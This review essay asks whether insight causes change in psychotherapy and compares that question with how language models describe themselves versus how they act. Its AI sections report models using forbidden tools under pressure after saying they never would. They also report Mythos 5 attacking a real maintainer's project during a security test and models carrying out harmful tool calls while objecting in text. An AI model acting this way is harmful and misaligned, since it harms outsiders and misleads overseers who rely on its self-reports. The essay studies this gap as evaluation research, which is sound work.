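# Does insight change behaviour? Evidence from psychotherapy and from training language models

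## What is insight, and what would show that it causes change?

Insight, in psychotherapy, is a patient's understanding of their own recurring patterns, where these come from and how they relate to symptoms. It is one of the oldest explanations of why talking to a therapist helps. In the 1890s, Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud thought that neurotic symptoms would disappear once patients became aware of repressed memories, and many later therapies kept some version of the idea. Researchers have since tried to find out whether insight produces improvement, follows it or only accompanies it. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, now have a related problem. They train models to report their own flaws, state their values and explain their tendencies, and need to know whether this changes how the models behave.

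An invented patient, a man of forty, ends every relationship as soon as it becomes serious. After a year of therapy, he can give a good account of why he does this. His father left without warning when he was nine, and ever since he has made sure to be the one who leaves. Then his girlfriend suggests that they live together. He breaks up with her within the week, and at the next session he correctly explains why.

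In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared language models' predictions about their own behaviour with what the models did. One test they used, PropensityBench, gives a model a task and two equally effective tools, one safe and one forbidden, then puts the model under increasing pressure. When asked in how many of 100 such situations they would use the forbidden tool, every model answered zero. In the test, nine of the twelve model versions used it, on average about 42% of the time.

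### What therapists mean by insight

Insight has no settled definition. Psychodynamic therapists, whose methods descend from psychoanalysis, use the word to mean patients' understanding of how their past experiences connect with present ones, what their relationships are typically like, and how trouble with other people and with emotions contributes to their symptoms. *Association Between Insight and Outcome of Psychotherapy* (2018), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, uses this definition and contrasts it with others. In cognitive-behavioural therapy, which works on habits of thought and action, insight means noticing automatic negative thoughts, such as "she hasn't replied, so she must be angry with me". The patient and therapist may never discuss where the habit came from. Experiential therapists mean a new perspective that the patient reaches by going through an emotion in the session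 rather than by reasoning about it.

In 2007, a group of experts from several schools agreed on a definition of insight broad enough to cover all of these: "A conscious meaning shift involving new connections" (quoted in McAleavey and Castonguay, 2013, *Insight as a Common and Specific Impact of Psychotherapy*). This definition does not require the new connections to be correct.

Psychiatrists also speak of "insight into illness", meaning a patient's recognition of being ill. It matters because people who do not think they are ill have little reason to accept treatment. Someone who hears voices and takes them for a neighbour's radio lacks this kind of insight. The man who leaves his girlfriends has it, since he knows that he has a problem and came for help. In therapy he has gained the other kind, an explanation of the problem.

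How a patient arrives at an explanation may matter too. In *Becoming Aware Through Internal Exploration*, Kabrel and Aru (2025) imagine a therapist who hears a patient's complaint and immediately explains its full cause and advises how to solve it. They argue that most clinicians would not expect this to resolve anything, because patients have to explore the matter themselves before they can connect it with the rest of what they know. Their proposal is theoretical and still needs testing, but it points to a real difficulty for researchers, because a patient can repeat a therapist's explanation without having made that connection.

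### Knowing, saying and doing

Nobody observes a patient's understanding directly. Clinicians rated insight in 16 of the 22 studies in the 2018 meta-analysis, and patients rated themselves in the other six, so the evidence that a patient knows something comes largely from what the patient says. People's statements are often a poor guide to their behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites research in which people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several did not predict their choices in a real dilemma. It also cites several studies suggesting that professional ethicists behave no more ethically than comparison groups.

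For a model, saying means the text it produces when someone asks about its traits, values or likely actions. Doing means how it acts during a task, often by sending commands to software that runs programs, edits files or sends messages. The two can diverge widely, as simulations of a July 2026 security incident showed. In the incident, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation, adding evidence to the model's working notes that the maintainer was a real outsider. After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when questioned, that the attack would harm a real person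 and fell outside the exercise, but it still attacked in every run even after 16 additions.

The experiment supports the claim that information sufficient to produce the right answer to a question was not sufficient to stop the attack. This is a narrower claim than saying the model knew better. Whether anything in a model counts as insight is a separate dispute, and "self-description" is a safer term for what a model says about itself.

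### Four positions

Insight-oriented therapies are based on the idea that insight *causes* change. On this view, new understanding leads to relief because people who recognise an old reaction as it starts are freer to choose another. This would mean that the man in the example has not yet understood enough, or has understood only intellectually.

Many behavioural therapists think that change comes first and insight follows. For example, a patient might stay in a relationship for six months, for whatever reason, discover that nothing terrible happens, and only then see what he had been afraid of. The American psychologist Nicholas Hobbs similarly described insight as a by-product of successful therapy.

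Insight and improvement may also *both follow from something else*. All therapies share certain ingredients, such as a trusting relationship and the expectation of getting better. McAleavey and Castonguay note a suggestion that these common factors may directly produce the benefits of therapy, including insight. Insight and improvement would then rise together without either causing the other.

The remaining position is that insight is *necessary but not sufficient*. The patient has to understand the pattern and then practise something different. Many therapists hold a looser version, in which insight helps but does little without practice. Kabrel and Aru think awareness may achieve nothing if the relationship with the therapist is weak, if the realisation does not fit the person's goals, or if the person takes no action afterwards. The looser version is much harder to refute because it allows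 for many patients who recover without insight, whereas one well-documented case would disprove the strict version. The four positions may also each be right about different people.

### What would show a cause

The psychologist Alan Kazdin set out what a convincing case would need. *Mediators and Mechanisms of Change in Psychotherapy Research* (2007) explains the requirements in full, and *Understanding how and why psychotherapy leads to change* (2009) condenses them into a list.

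An *association* is the easiest item to satisfy. It means that patients who gain more insight should improve more. All four positions predict this, so finding it provides little evidence for one over another.

*Order in time* is a more useful test. If insight causes improvement, it has to come first, and researchers can only see that if they measure both repeatedly from the start. Kazdin gives the example of the alliance, the working bond between patient and therapist. Many studies found that a good alliance in mid-treatment predicted fewer symptoms at the end. But patients may have warmed to the therapist because they already felt better by mid-treatment, and careful measurement has more than once shown that the improvement came first. In cognitive therapy for depression, too, patients can improve before the therapist has begun to work on their thoughts, or without their thoughts changing.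 Kazdin concludes that changed thinking is not necessary for recovery.

*Experimental manipulation* means changing the supposed cause and observing the outcome. Researchers cannot randomly assign insight itself, but they can randomly assign the techniques therapists use to try to produce it. A dismantling trial does this by comparing a therapy with the same therapy minus one component.

*Specificity* requires that insight explain the change better than rival factors do. If patients in a successful therapy also became more hopeful and more attached to their therapists, and hope predicts recovery as well as insight does, the case for insight is weak.

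Last, there should be a *plausible mechanism*, a step-by-step account of how the cause leads to the effect. Kazdin gives the example of smoking, which studies had shown to cause lung cancer before anyone could explain how. The mechanism emerged when researchers found that a chemical in the smoke mutates DNA at the same sites where lung cancer cells show damage. For insight, the account would have to explain how a man gets from seeing why he leaves to staying, a process Freud called "working through".

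Kazdin's list also includes consistency across studies and a gradient, in which more insight brings more change, though he allows that a cause may work without a gradient. A single study is unlikely to satisfy every item. In 2009 he concluded that, with isolated exceptions, nobody knew why or how any psychotherapy worked.

### Mediation, and how it can mislead

A mediator is a variable through which a treatment produces part of its effect. The usual way to look for one is to multiply two numbers. Suppose a trial, with figures invented for the purpose, in which chance decides whether patients receive a therapy with insight work or the same therapy without it. At the end, the patients who had the insight work score 4 points higher on a scale of insight. Call this *a*. When the analyst compares patients within the same group, each extra point of insight goes with 1.5 extra points of symptom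 improvement. Call this *b*. The indirect effect, the part that seems to travel through insight, is

*a* × *b* = 4 × 1.5 = 6 points.

Suppose the insight-work group improved by 9 points more overall, and 6 of those points are attributed to insight. The other 3 are the direct effect, the improvement that the treatment produced in other ways. The analyst reports that insight mediates two thirds of the benefit.

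Now suppose that insight has no effect on symptoms. The insight work improves the relationship between patient and therapist by 2 points on a scale the trial didn't use. Each point adds 2 points of insight, because patients explore more freely with someone they trust, and separately adds 3 points of symptom improvement. The insight-work group therefore gains 2 × 2 = 4 points of insight, as before. Within either group, a patient whose relationship is one point better has 2 more points of insight and 3 more of improvement, so the analyst again finds 1.5 points of improvement for each point of insight. The relationship contributes 2 × 3 = 6 points of improvement and something else contributes 3, for a total of 9. The analyst has the same figures as before and would write the same report.

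Randomisation does not solve this. Patients were assigned to the insight work at random, so *a* is a fair estimate of what that work does to insight. But *b* depends on which patients within a group became insightful, and that was not randomised. Order in time may not settle it either, since a good relationship in week 3 could bring insight in week 8 and relief in week 12. Researchers can measure the relationship and adjust for it, but they can't adjust for other possible causes they did not measure. Kazdin's definition of a mediator includes the warning that it may be standing in for some other variable it correlates with. A new therapy that raised insight by 4 points without changing the relationship would distinguish the two explanations. Patients would gain 6 points from it if insight were the cause, and nothing if the relationship were.

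### How developers train a language model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next in a text. In *pretraining*, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of what actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including an interview with an imaginary AI.

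*Fine-tuning* is further training of that model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *demonstration training*, the examples show the behaviour the developer wants, such as a chat in which an assistant admits a mistake, or the record of a programming task done honestly. *Document training* uses generated texts, written in the style of ordinary web pages, that describe the model or AI systems in general. For example, a news article might mention that a certain model always admits its mistakes. The model being trained learns to predict the article's words but doesn't practise admitting mistakes. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

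Each of these methods directly changes only the kind of output in the training material. Training a model to answer "I would never use a forbidden tool" makes that answer more likely. It would also make the model less likely to use the tool hours into a difficult task if the answer and the action depend on the same internal processes. They might, since the same weights produce both. Developers can find out only with a held-out test, whose scenarios differ from anything in the training data.

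There is some direct evidence that a model's self-description and behaviour can change separately. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added a fixed pattern of numbers to the internal activity of four small models as they ran, without changing their weights. Patterns derived from descriptions of a risk-taking person, or of a matching personality, shifted the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons and their behaviour in two gambling tasks in none of 40. Patterns derived from the models' own earlier choices shifted behaviour in all 16 comparisons, but self-description only weakly. The experiment steered the models rather than training them, and they were far smaller than current commercial ones, but the results rule out the simple picture in which one internal setting for risk controls both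 self-description and behaviour. A model's words and actions can also conflict within one reply. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), a set of tests for models that operate software tools, an automated judge found that in about one in twelve cases where a model made a substantive tool call, the model refused or objected in its text but carried out the harmful action anyway.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but to check this, they would need detailed information about how Anthropic trained it. Training on self-description can also change behaviour unintentionally. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models became better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but their behaviour also changed, so their predictions partly described how they used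 to behave.

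## Do patients who gain more insight improve more?

On average they do, moderately. The best estimate comes from *Association Between Insight and Outcome of Psychotherapy*, in which Simone Jennissen and colleagues at Heidelberg University pooled all the studies they could find that measured both insight and outcome. They found a correlation of 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This satisfies the first and easiest item on Kazdin's list, association, but it is much weaker evidence for the other items, because most of the studies were small and few could show whether insight or improvement came first.

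### Finding the studies

Jennissen and colleagues registered their plan in advance. They searched four databases for work in English or German that combined "insight", "insightfulness" or "self-understanding" with "psychotherapy" or "counseling", then checked reference lists and asked experts for missing studies. The search, last run in April 2018, produced 13,849 records. After removing duplicates, they screened 12,780 titles and abstracts, read 261 publications in full and kept 22 studies. One study reported separate results for psychodynamic and cognitive-behavioural therapy, so they had 23 correlations to combine.

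To qualify, a study had to involve adults who had sought treatment for a psychological problem and were seeing a trained therapist. It also had to measure insight during treatment or at its end, not only beforehand, and measure outcome at the same time as insight or later.

The 22 studies covered 1,112 patients, with an average age of 35. Most of the studies were of individual outpatient therapy, and the patients' diagnoses included depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Treatment lasted a median of 20 sessions and ranged from 1 to 1,118. Twelve of the 23 treatments were psychodynamic, and the others included cognitive-behavioural therapy, counselling and emotion-focused therapy.

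Between them, the researchers used 18 measures of insight and 27 of outcome. Some of the insight measures are close to the definition that Jennissen and colleagues started from, such as a questionnaire on how well patients understand their patterns with other people. Others are further from it, such as the Experiencing Scale, used in one study of cognitive therapy, on which raters judge how deeply a patient engages with feelings during a session. The man who leaves his girlfriends could score well on the questionnaire and badly on the Experiencing Scale.

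### What a correlation of 0.31 means

Squaring the correlation of 0.31 gives 0.096, so differences in insight account for about 10% of the variance in outcome between patients. The other 90% reflects other factors, including measurement error. A correlation can't show whether insight produces any of the benefit of therapy. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 patients with above-average insight will also have an above-average outcome, compared with 50 if insight and outcome were unrelated.

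The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.22 to 0.40, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall result. Small samples may explain why 11 of the 23 correlations were not statistically significant in the original studies. A study needs about 80 patients to have a four in five chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.31, and only five of the 23 samples were that large. About half had 33 patients or fewer, and studies that small would miss such a correlation more often than not.

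The small samples may also explain why reviewers describe the same research so differently. Kabrel and Aru report consistent evidence that greater awareness goes with better outcomes. Front, Yaffe-Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Insight as a Dual-Perspective Construct*, call the results mixed because some researchers found a significant relationship and others did not. Small studies of a moderate relationship would produce both kinds of result.

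Chance does not account for all of the variation, however. Jennissen and colleagues estimated that about 60% of the variability in the correlations came from real differences between the studies. They put the standard deviation of the true effects, known as tau, at 0.19. This makes it possible to work out where the true correlation might fall in a new study, with its own patients, therapy and measures. The calculation uses a transformed scale on which 0.31 becomes 0.32. Two standard deviations down and up give

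0.32 − (2 × 0.19) = −0.06 and 0.32 + (2 × 0.19) = 0.70,

which convert back to correlations of about −0.06 and 0.60. In some settings, then, insight may have almost nothing to do with outcome, and in others the relationship may be strong. About one setting in eight would have a true correlation below 0.1. Tau is itself uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.28. At the low end, the range for a new study would shrink to between 0.12 and 0.48, and at the high end it would stretch from −0.24 to 0.71.

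Jennissen and colleagues wanted to compare psychodynamic therapy with other treatments, patients with and without personality disorders, and clinicians' ratings of insight with patients' own, but they had too few studies. They estimated that the chance of detecting a real difference was below 20%. The correlations between insight and improvement ranged from 0.01 to 0.59 in psychodynamic therapy, from −0.08 to 0.34 in cognitive-behavioural therapy and from 0.24 to 0.68 in counselling. Only four of the correlations, from 176 patients, came purely from cognitive-behavioural therapy, which is too few to conclude that insight matters less in that treatment.

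### What the studies can say about order

The researchers correlated insight with outcome in four ways. The table groups the 23 effects by method and gives the total number of patients in each group.

| What the researchers correlated | Effects | Patients | Could improvement have come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight and outcome in the same session | 5 | 209 | Yes |
| Insight and later outcome | 3 | 59 | Less likely, though patients may already have been improving |
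| Insight and change in outcome | 6 | 331 | Yes, if much of the change came before the measurement of insight |
| Change in insight and change in outcome | 9 | 513 | Yes, if both changes cover the same period |

(The text of the meta-analysis counts five effects in the third group, but its list of studies shows six, the number needed to reach 23.)

The same-session studies are the weakest, because a patient who leaves a session feeling better may well report having understood something, whatever happened in the session. Measuring outcome later is an improvement, but only three effects came from studies that did this, and they covered 5% of the patients. One of the three came from a study of psychoanalytic counselling by Kivlighan and colleagues. Front and colleagues report that when a patient's insight rose in one session of that study, the patient's main complaints were milder at the next.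 This is close to a test of whether insight comes before improvement, but the study had only 12 patients.

Jennissen and colleagues regard comparing change in insight with change in outcome as more rigorous. This comparison removes lasting differences between patients. For example, people who are articulate and only mildly unwell when they arrive will score high on insight and low on symptoms at any point, even if therapy does nothing. These nine effects are also the only ones that concern patients who gained insight. The other 14 use the level of insight at some point, some of which patients may have had before therapy.

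But if a patient's insight and mood both improve between January and June, scores from only those two months can't show which improved first. A few researchers measured gains in insight over an earlier period than the improvement. In a 1994 study by Høglend and colleagues, the insight that 43 patients gained between intake and a two-year follow-up predicted their improvement at four years. Jennissen and colleagues gave no separate average for each study design, so it is unclear whether the correlation holds in the studies that can best test which change came first. They examined the order of change in a study published in 2021.

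### Who did the rating

If the same therapist rates a patient's insight and recovery, the scores will tend to agree even where insight and recovery do not, because a therapist who has spent a year helping a patient understand himself has reasons to believe both that he does and that he is better. For *Association Between Insight and Outcome of Psychotherapy*, two of the researchers independently scored each study on a 16-item form. Two of the items cover whether different people rated insight and outcome, and whether they did so in different sessions. The researchers found a notable risk of distortion in about half the studies, from problems like these and others such as patients dropping out or unclear timing. In three of the 23 cases, the insight and outcome scores came from the same questionnaire or interview.

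Ratings made by the same person can agree very closely. Stracuzzi (2006), in *Universal diverse orientation's relationship to working alliance, transference, insight, and outcomes*, studied 88 pairs of male therapists and gay or bisexual male clients. The therapists' ratings of the client's insight, the alliance and other factors accounted for 66% to 75% of the variance in their own ratings of outcome. For the clients' ratings, the figure was 53% to 61%. These figures combine several ratings, so they can't be compared directly with the 10% for insight alone, but they are high enough to suggest that each person's general impression of how the therapy was going influenced all their ratings.

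None of the 22 studies had a preregistered protocol, and none of the researchers reported precautions against favouring their own therapy, such as hiding patients' outcomes from the people who rated insight. Only three studies accounted for differences between therapists, although a skilled therapist's patients may gain more insight and also recover better for separate reasons. Heidelberg University Hospital, where Jennissen and colleagues carried out the project, says the earlier research had significant methodological shortcomings.

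Some of the weaknesses, however, would make the estimate too low. Unreliable measures usually weaken a correlation, and about a third of the studies had a high risk of poor measurement. Jennissen and colleagues also entered a correlation as zero when it was reported only as non-significant, without a number. They checked for publication bias, the tendency of disappointing results to stay unpublished. The standard correction fills in studies that seem to be missing, and here it added two with high correlations, which raised the average to 0.35. So there is little sign that unpublished failures explain the result. Shared raters remain a more serious worry, because this correction cannot detect a bias in the published studies themselves.

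### The comparison with the alliance

The meta-analysis appeared with an editorial, *Insight Into Insight in Psychotherapy* (Høglend, 2018), by Per Høglend, a psychiatrist at the University of Oslo who had co-written three of the 22 studies. He thought the work was generally well done and called its findings "preliminary support" for the importance of insight. His main reservation was that pooling different disorders, treatments, outcome scales and designs, though it makes up for small samples, makes the average harder to apply to any particular patient. Like Kazdin, he noted that an association alone does not establish a mechanism. He also wanted to know which techniques increase insight, which his own group had studied in trials of transference work, where the therapist discusses how the patient relates to the therapist.

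Høglend and the Heidelberg researchers both correctly point out that the correlation for insight is about as large as the one for the alliance. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome, or about 8% of variance. But they had 295 samples and about 30,000 patients, and their confidence interval was 0.256 to 0.299, while the interval for insight is about four times as wide.

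The two percentages can't be added to give 18%. Patients who work well with their therapists may also gain more insight, in which case the percentages partly overlap. Jennissen and colleagues combined unadjusted correlations where they could get them, so their estimate doesn't show how much of the relationship would remain among patients with equally good alliances, or whether insight meets Kazdin's requirement of specificity.

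The timing of measurements could also have raised the figure for insight, especially in the five same-session studies. In the alliance research, the correlation with outcome was 0.22 when researchers measured the alliance in the first five sessions and 0.30 when they measured it in the last few. Flückiger and colleagues had expected this difference because things measured close together usually correlate more strongly.

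In *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2020), a meta-analysis of individual patient data, improvements in the alliance early in therapy preceded a fall in symptoms, which in turn preceded further improvements in the alliance. Insight could well follow the same pattern. If so, the 0.31 would partly reflect insight helping patients recover and partly reflect recovery helping them see themselves more clearly.

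### Evidence since 2018

No later meta-analysis appears to have updated the estimate for insight, but more recent ones cover related subjects. Simply Psychology's *Association Between Interpretations and Psychotherapy Outcome* describes a 2024 meta-analysis of interpretations, the remarks with which therapists try to make patients aware of recurring patterns. Patients may or may not understand more as a result of these remarks. *Emotional changes and outcomes in psychotherapy* (Sønderland and Solbakken, 2024) reviewed changes in patients' emotions. *Alliance in internet-based interventions* (2026) gave a newer estimate for the alliance, a correlation with outcome of 0.21 in treatment over the internet. Agreement on the tasks of therapy predicted outcome better than the personal bond did.

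The single study by Front and colleagues is useful because it tried to deal with the problem of who rates insight. At a university counselling centre in Israel, 393 patients rated how well they understood themselves on a five-point scale. A clinician then interviewed each patient for 90 minutes and gave a separate rating. When patient and clinician agreed that insight was low at the start, symptoms fell more during treatment than when they agreed that it was high. When they agreed that insight had grown, larger gains in insight were associated with larger falls in symptoms, unless the gains were minimal.

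Patients with little insight generally arrived with more symptoms, so they had more room to improve, which helps explain the first result. That result also shows why a study of patients' level of insight can give a different answer from a study of their gains. The result about gains fits the meta-analysis, but of the 393 people who started, only 98 returned the follow-up questionnaire, and clinicians re-interviewed only 36 of those. Front and colleagues treated this part of the study as exploratory. They also collected the ratings of insight and symptoms at the same follow-up, a few months after therapy had ended, so they could not tell which had changed first.

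## Does insight come before improvement or after it?

Researchers have found evidence for both orders. In several studies of psychodynamic therapy, patients who gained insight early improved more later. In other treatments, patients improved a good deal while gaining little insight, or kept the improvement after the insight had faded. Few researchers have measured the same patients often enough to show how much insight and improvement contribute to each other.

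In *Sources of gain in psychotherapy* (1962), Nicholas Hobbs argued that insight comes after improvement, if it comes at all. He thought that patients change because of other things that happen in therapy, such as being close to someone without getting hurt. On this view, a patient's explanation of an old pattern could be correct and still have played no part in changing it.

*Insight as a mechanism of change in dynamic therapy* (Jennissen, Connolly Gibbons and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the opposing view with a depressed patient who longs for a partner's care but always seems to be rejected. In therapy, the patient realises that neglectful caregivers taught them to be wary of people, and that others mistake this wariness for dislike and turn away. The patient slowly starts to behave differently, other people respond more warmly, and the patient's mood improves. Because several steps separate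 the insight from the relief, this account predicts a delay between them. If Hobbs was right, insight should grow after patients have begun to change.

### A trial with three measurements

Jennissen and colleagues tested the psychodynamic account with data from a community mental health centre in Pennsylvania, where an earlier team had randomly assigned 237 people with major depression to dynamic or cognitive therapy. Patients could have up to 16 weekly sessions over five months. The dynamic therapists helped patients understand a troublesome pattern in their relationships. The cognitive therapists encouraged patients to become more active and taught them to question negative thoughts.

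Three graduate students listened to recordings of each patient's first session, the last session before the two-month assessment and the second-to-last session of treatment. They rated how well the patient understood their own patterns of relating to other people. Nobody told the students which therapy they were hearing, though they may have guessed. Clinical evaluators separately interviewed the patients about their depression at the start, at month 2 and at month 5. Only 100 patients attended at least two sessions and completed all three assessments. The table gives their average scores, with higher numbers meaning more insight or worse depression.

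| | Start | Month 2 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight, dynamic therapy (54 patients) | 0.80 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Insight, cognitive therapy (46 patients) | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Depression, dynamic therapy | 21.6 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| Depression, cognitive therapy | 20.1 | 15.0 | 13.6 |

(The insight scores at month 5 come from 80 of the 100 patients.)

In dynamic therapy, insight had risen by month 2, but depression had barely changed. Most of the drop in depression came later. In cognitive therapy, depression fell by five points in the first two months, and insight ended close to where it had started. Patients can evidently improve a good deal without gaining much insight into their relationships, which counts against this kind of insight being necessary for improvement.

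Group averages can't show whether the patients who gained insight were the ones who later improved. The researchers therefore used each patient's gain in insight up to month 2 to predict the change in their depression between months 2 and 5. In dynamic therapy, each extra point of insight went with a further fall of 5.6 points in depression. But few patients gained close to a whole point, and the average gain of 0.22 corresponds to a fall of about 1.2 points. In cognitive therapy, each extra point of insight went with a fall of only 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero.

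### Why the missing difference matters

The difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant, so we can't conclude that insight helps more in dynamic therapy than in cognitive therapy. The difference was 5.6 − 0.4 = 5.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 11.8. If insight mattered equally in both therapies, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The estimate for cognitive therapy was also so imprecise that the true effect there could be nearly as large as the estimate for dynamic therapy.

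A clear difference between the two therapies would have helped to rule out another explanation, that patients who gain insight early are more motivated and motivated patients tend to recover. In that case early insight should predict recovery in both therapies, so motivation would be a less convincing explanation if early insight predicted recovery only where therapists were working on insight. The trial does not settle the question. When Jennissen and colleagues estimated a single effect for all 100 patients, it was 3.2 points and also fell short of significance.

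The analysis has other weaknesses. The researchers adjusted for how depressed patients were at the start, but not for how much they had changed by month 2. Patients who were still very depressed then had more room to improve, however much insight they had gained. In cognitive therapy, about four fifths of the average improvement came in the first two months, before the period when the researchers looked for an effect of insight. They also had to leave out more than half of the patients in the original trial, mostly because of early dropout, although they adjusted for characteristics that predicted dropout.

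One result counts against Hobbs's view that insight is a by-product of feeling better. When the researchers compared changes in insight and depression over the same months, they found no significant relationship. If Hobbs were right, the patients who felt better should also have gained more insight. But the sample was small, and insight could also take time to follow improvement.

### Longer follow-ups

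*Unique and Common Mechanisms of Change across Cognitive and Dynamic Psychotherapies* (Connolly Gibbons, Crits-Christoph and colleagues, 2009) pooled data from 184 patients in studies of the two types of therapy. It measured self-understanding and symptoms at the start and end of treatment and six months later. Kabrel and Aru report that patients whose self-understanding had grown more during treatment had a larger fall in anxiety in the six months after it ended. This held after adjustment for how much their symptoms had changed during treatment, so the result is less likely to merely reflect patients who were already recovering well. Patients who gained more self-understanding might still have differed in other ways, such as in how much support they had at home.

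Kallestad and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 49 patients with anxious-type personality disorders, such as avoidant personality disorder, to 40 weekly sessions of dynamic or cognitive therapy. According to Jennissen and colleagues, insight gained between sessions 6 and 36 predicted improvement in symptoms and relationships with other people over two years, but only in the dynamic group. Kallestad and colleagues did not formally test the difference between the groups, which is one reason for the 2021 study. The pattern is more credible because it appeared in two trials, but neither has shown that the link between insight and improvement differs between the therapies.

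The Munich Psychotherapy Study covered longer treatments. It compared 100 patients in three therapies without full randomisation (*Comparison of cognitive-behaviour therapy with psychoanalytic and psychodynamic therapy for depressed patients*, 2012). In a separate analysis, researchers rated 242 sessions from the middle of therapy for 67 of the patients who had completed treatment. They used the Experiencing Scale, which measures how deeply a patient engages with feelings. Patients with higher ratings were less depressed at the three-year follow-up, whichever therapy they had received, but the ratings did not predict general distress.

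This result suggests that insight may matter in cognitive-behavioural therapy too, at least if the Experiencing Scale measures it. It is weaker evidence about whether insight or improvement comes first, because the analysis included symptoms before treatment and at follow-up but not in between, when the researchers rated insight. Patients with high ratings may already have been feeling better by then.

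### Following one patient over time

All of these studies compare patients with one another. A patient in therapy wants to know whether gaining insight will make *them* feel better, and the answer can be the opposite of what a comparison between patients suggests.

Suppose Anna's insight score alternates between 7 and 8 from week to week. Her depression score is 9 after a week at 7 and 11 after a week at 8. Ben's insight alternates between 3 and 4, and his depression is 19 after a week at 3 and 21 after a week at 4. Anna always has more insight than Ben and is less depressed, so comparing them would suggest that insight goes with better mood. But for each of them, depression is higher after a week of more insight, perhaps because it is painful to see one's own patterns.

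The Pennsylvania researchers compared changes instead of levels, which removes the lasting difference between Anna and Ben. But they still compared one person's change with another's, and a patient whose marriage is getting better may both gain more insight and recover faster than one who has just lost a job.

A *cross-lagged model* tests both orders at once. It uses patients' earlier insight and depression to predict their later depression, and uses the same two scores to predict their later insight. The *random-intercept* version also estimates each patient's usual level of insight and of depression, and looks only at departures from it. In simplified form:

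insight now = *a* × insight last time + *b* × depression last time

depression now = *c* × depression last time + *d* × insight last time

Each term is the patient's distance above or below their own usual level. The numbers *a* and *c* account for the tendency of one bad month to follow another. If insight leads to improvement, *d* should be negative, because a patient with more insight than usual should later be less depressed than usual. If improvement leads to insight, *b* should be negative. Both can be true, and the model estimates the size of each effect.

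Jennissen and colleagues suggested this model for future research because their sample was too small for it. Even with enough patients, the model would not prove that insight causes change, because it controls for what stays constant about a patient but not for things that vary over time, such as the relationship with the therapist.

Town, Falkenström and colleagues (2022), in *The Anger-Depression Mechanism in Dynamic Therapy*, used a related method that tracks variation within each patient. They studied only 27 patients, all with depression that had not responded adequately to medication, but had recordings of 475 sessions. Raters scored how much anger and insight patients showed, and patients completed a depression questionnaire before each session. When patients experienced more anger in a session, they also tended to show more insight and to be less depressed by the next session.

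This held for patients with low or average levels of personality difficulties, which included trouble identifying their own feelings and getting on with others. Patients with the most difficulties seemed to improve through a better relationship with the therapist instead. Both effects were small, and Town and colleagues set out to test whether insight predicted later depression, not whether depression predicted later insight. But their results support the possibility that insight comes first for some patients and matters little for others.

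The order may also depend on the stage of treatment. PsyPost's *Better personality functioning at the end of therapy* describes a study that measured personality functioning in German hospital patients. Personality functioning is broader than insight and includes the ability to regulate oneself. Patients who arrived more depressed tended to improve less in personality functioning during their stay. After patients left, their personality functioning at discharge became a more important predictor of how they would be doing a year later. One of the researchers suggested that the clinic had provided structure that patients then had to supply for themselves.

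### When insight fades and the improvement lasts

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder have intrusive fears and carry out rituals, such as repeated washing, to relieve them. In exposure treatment, they face what they fear without performing the ritual. "Insight" in this research means recognising that the fears and rituals are unreasonable, which is closer to insight into illness than to understanding a pattern and its origins.

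Tjelle, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Concentrated ERP for Patients With Difficult‐to‐Treat OCD*, studied 163 adults in Norway who had relapsed after exposure treatment or not responded to it. The patients had four more consecutive days of exposure treatment. Interviewers rated their insight from 0 (excellent) to 4 (delusional). The average improved from 0.59 to 0.33 over the four days, then worsened to 0.48 at three months and 0.53 at a year. Symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 40, fell from 27.0 to 12.4 and were at 14.4 a year later. After a year, the patients had on average lost about three quarters of their gain in insight but kept almost nine tenths of their improvement in symptoms.

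Most of the relief seems not to have depended on keeping the new insight. But patients whose insight improved more during the four days also had milder symptoms three months and a year later, even after adjustment for how much their symptoms had fallen during treatment. Tjelle and colleagues therefore think insight may be part of how exposure works, though they acknowledge it may be a by-product. They measured insight and symptoms only before and after the four days, so they could not tell which changed first. They also measured insight with a single interview item, on which 58% of the patients already had the best possible rating at the start.

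Tjelle and colleagues also cite earlier research in which insight improved when patients took effective medication. This is perhaps better evidence for Hobbs's order, since medication doesn't work by explaining anything to patients. The most natural explanation is that a fear is easier to see as unreasonable once it is less intense.

### Sudden gains

Some patients improve so abruptly that researchers can look at what happened just before. A *sudden gain* is a large drop in symptoms from one session to the next, well beyond the patient's usual ups and downs. *Sudden gains in face-to-face and internet-based cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* cites a meta-analysis of 50 studies in which 14% to 62% of patients had one.

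Tang and DeRubeis (1999), in *Sudden gains and critical sessions in cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression*, found that sudden drops in patients' depression scores averaged 11 points on a standard questionnaire and made up half of the patients' total improvement. Patients who had these drops were less depressed than the others at the end of treatment and 18 months later. The researchers saw substantial changes in patients' thinking in the session just before a drop, but few in the comparison sessions. In this kind of research, such a change could be noticing the belief behind a bad mood or giving that belief up.

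After the drop, patients worked better with their therapists and their thinking changed further. Tang and DeRubeis called this an "upward spiral". If they are right, new understanding and improvement each lead to more of the other, so the question of which comes first has no single answer, even for one patient.

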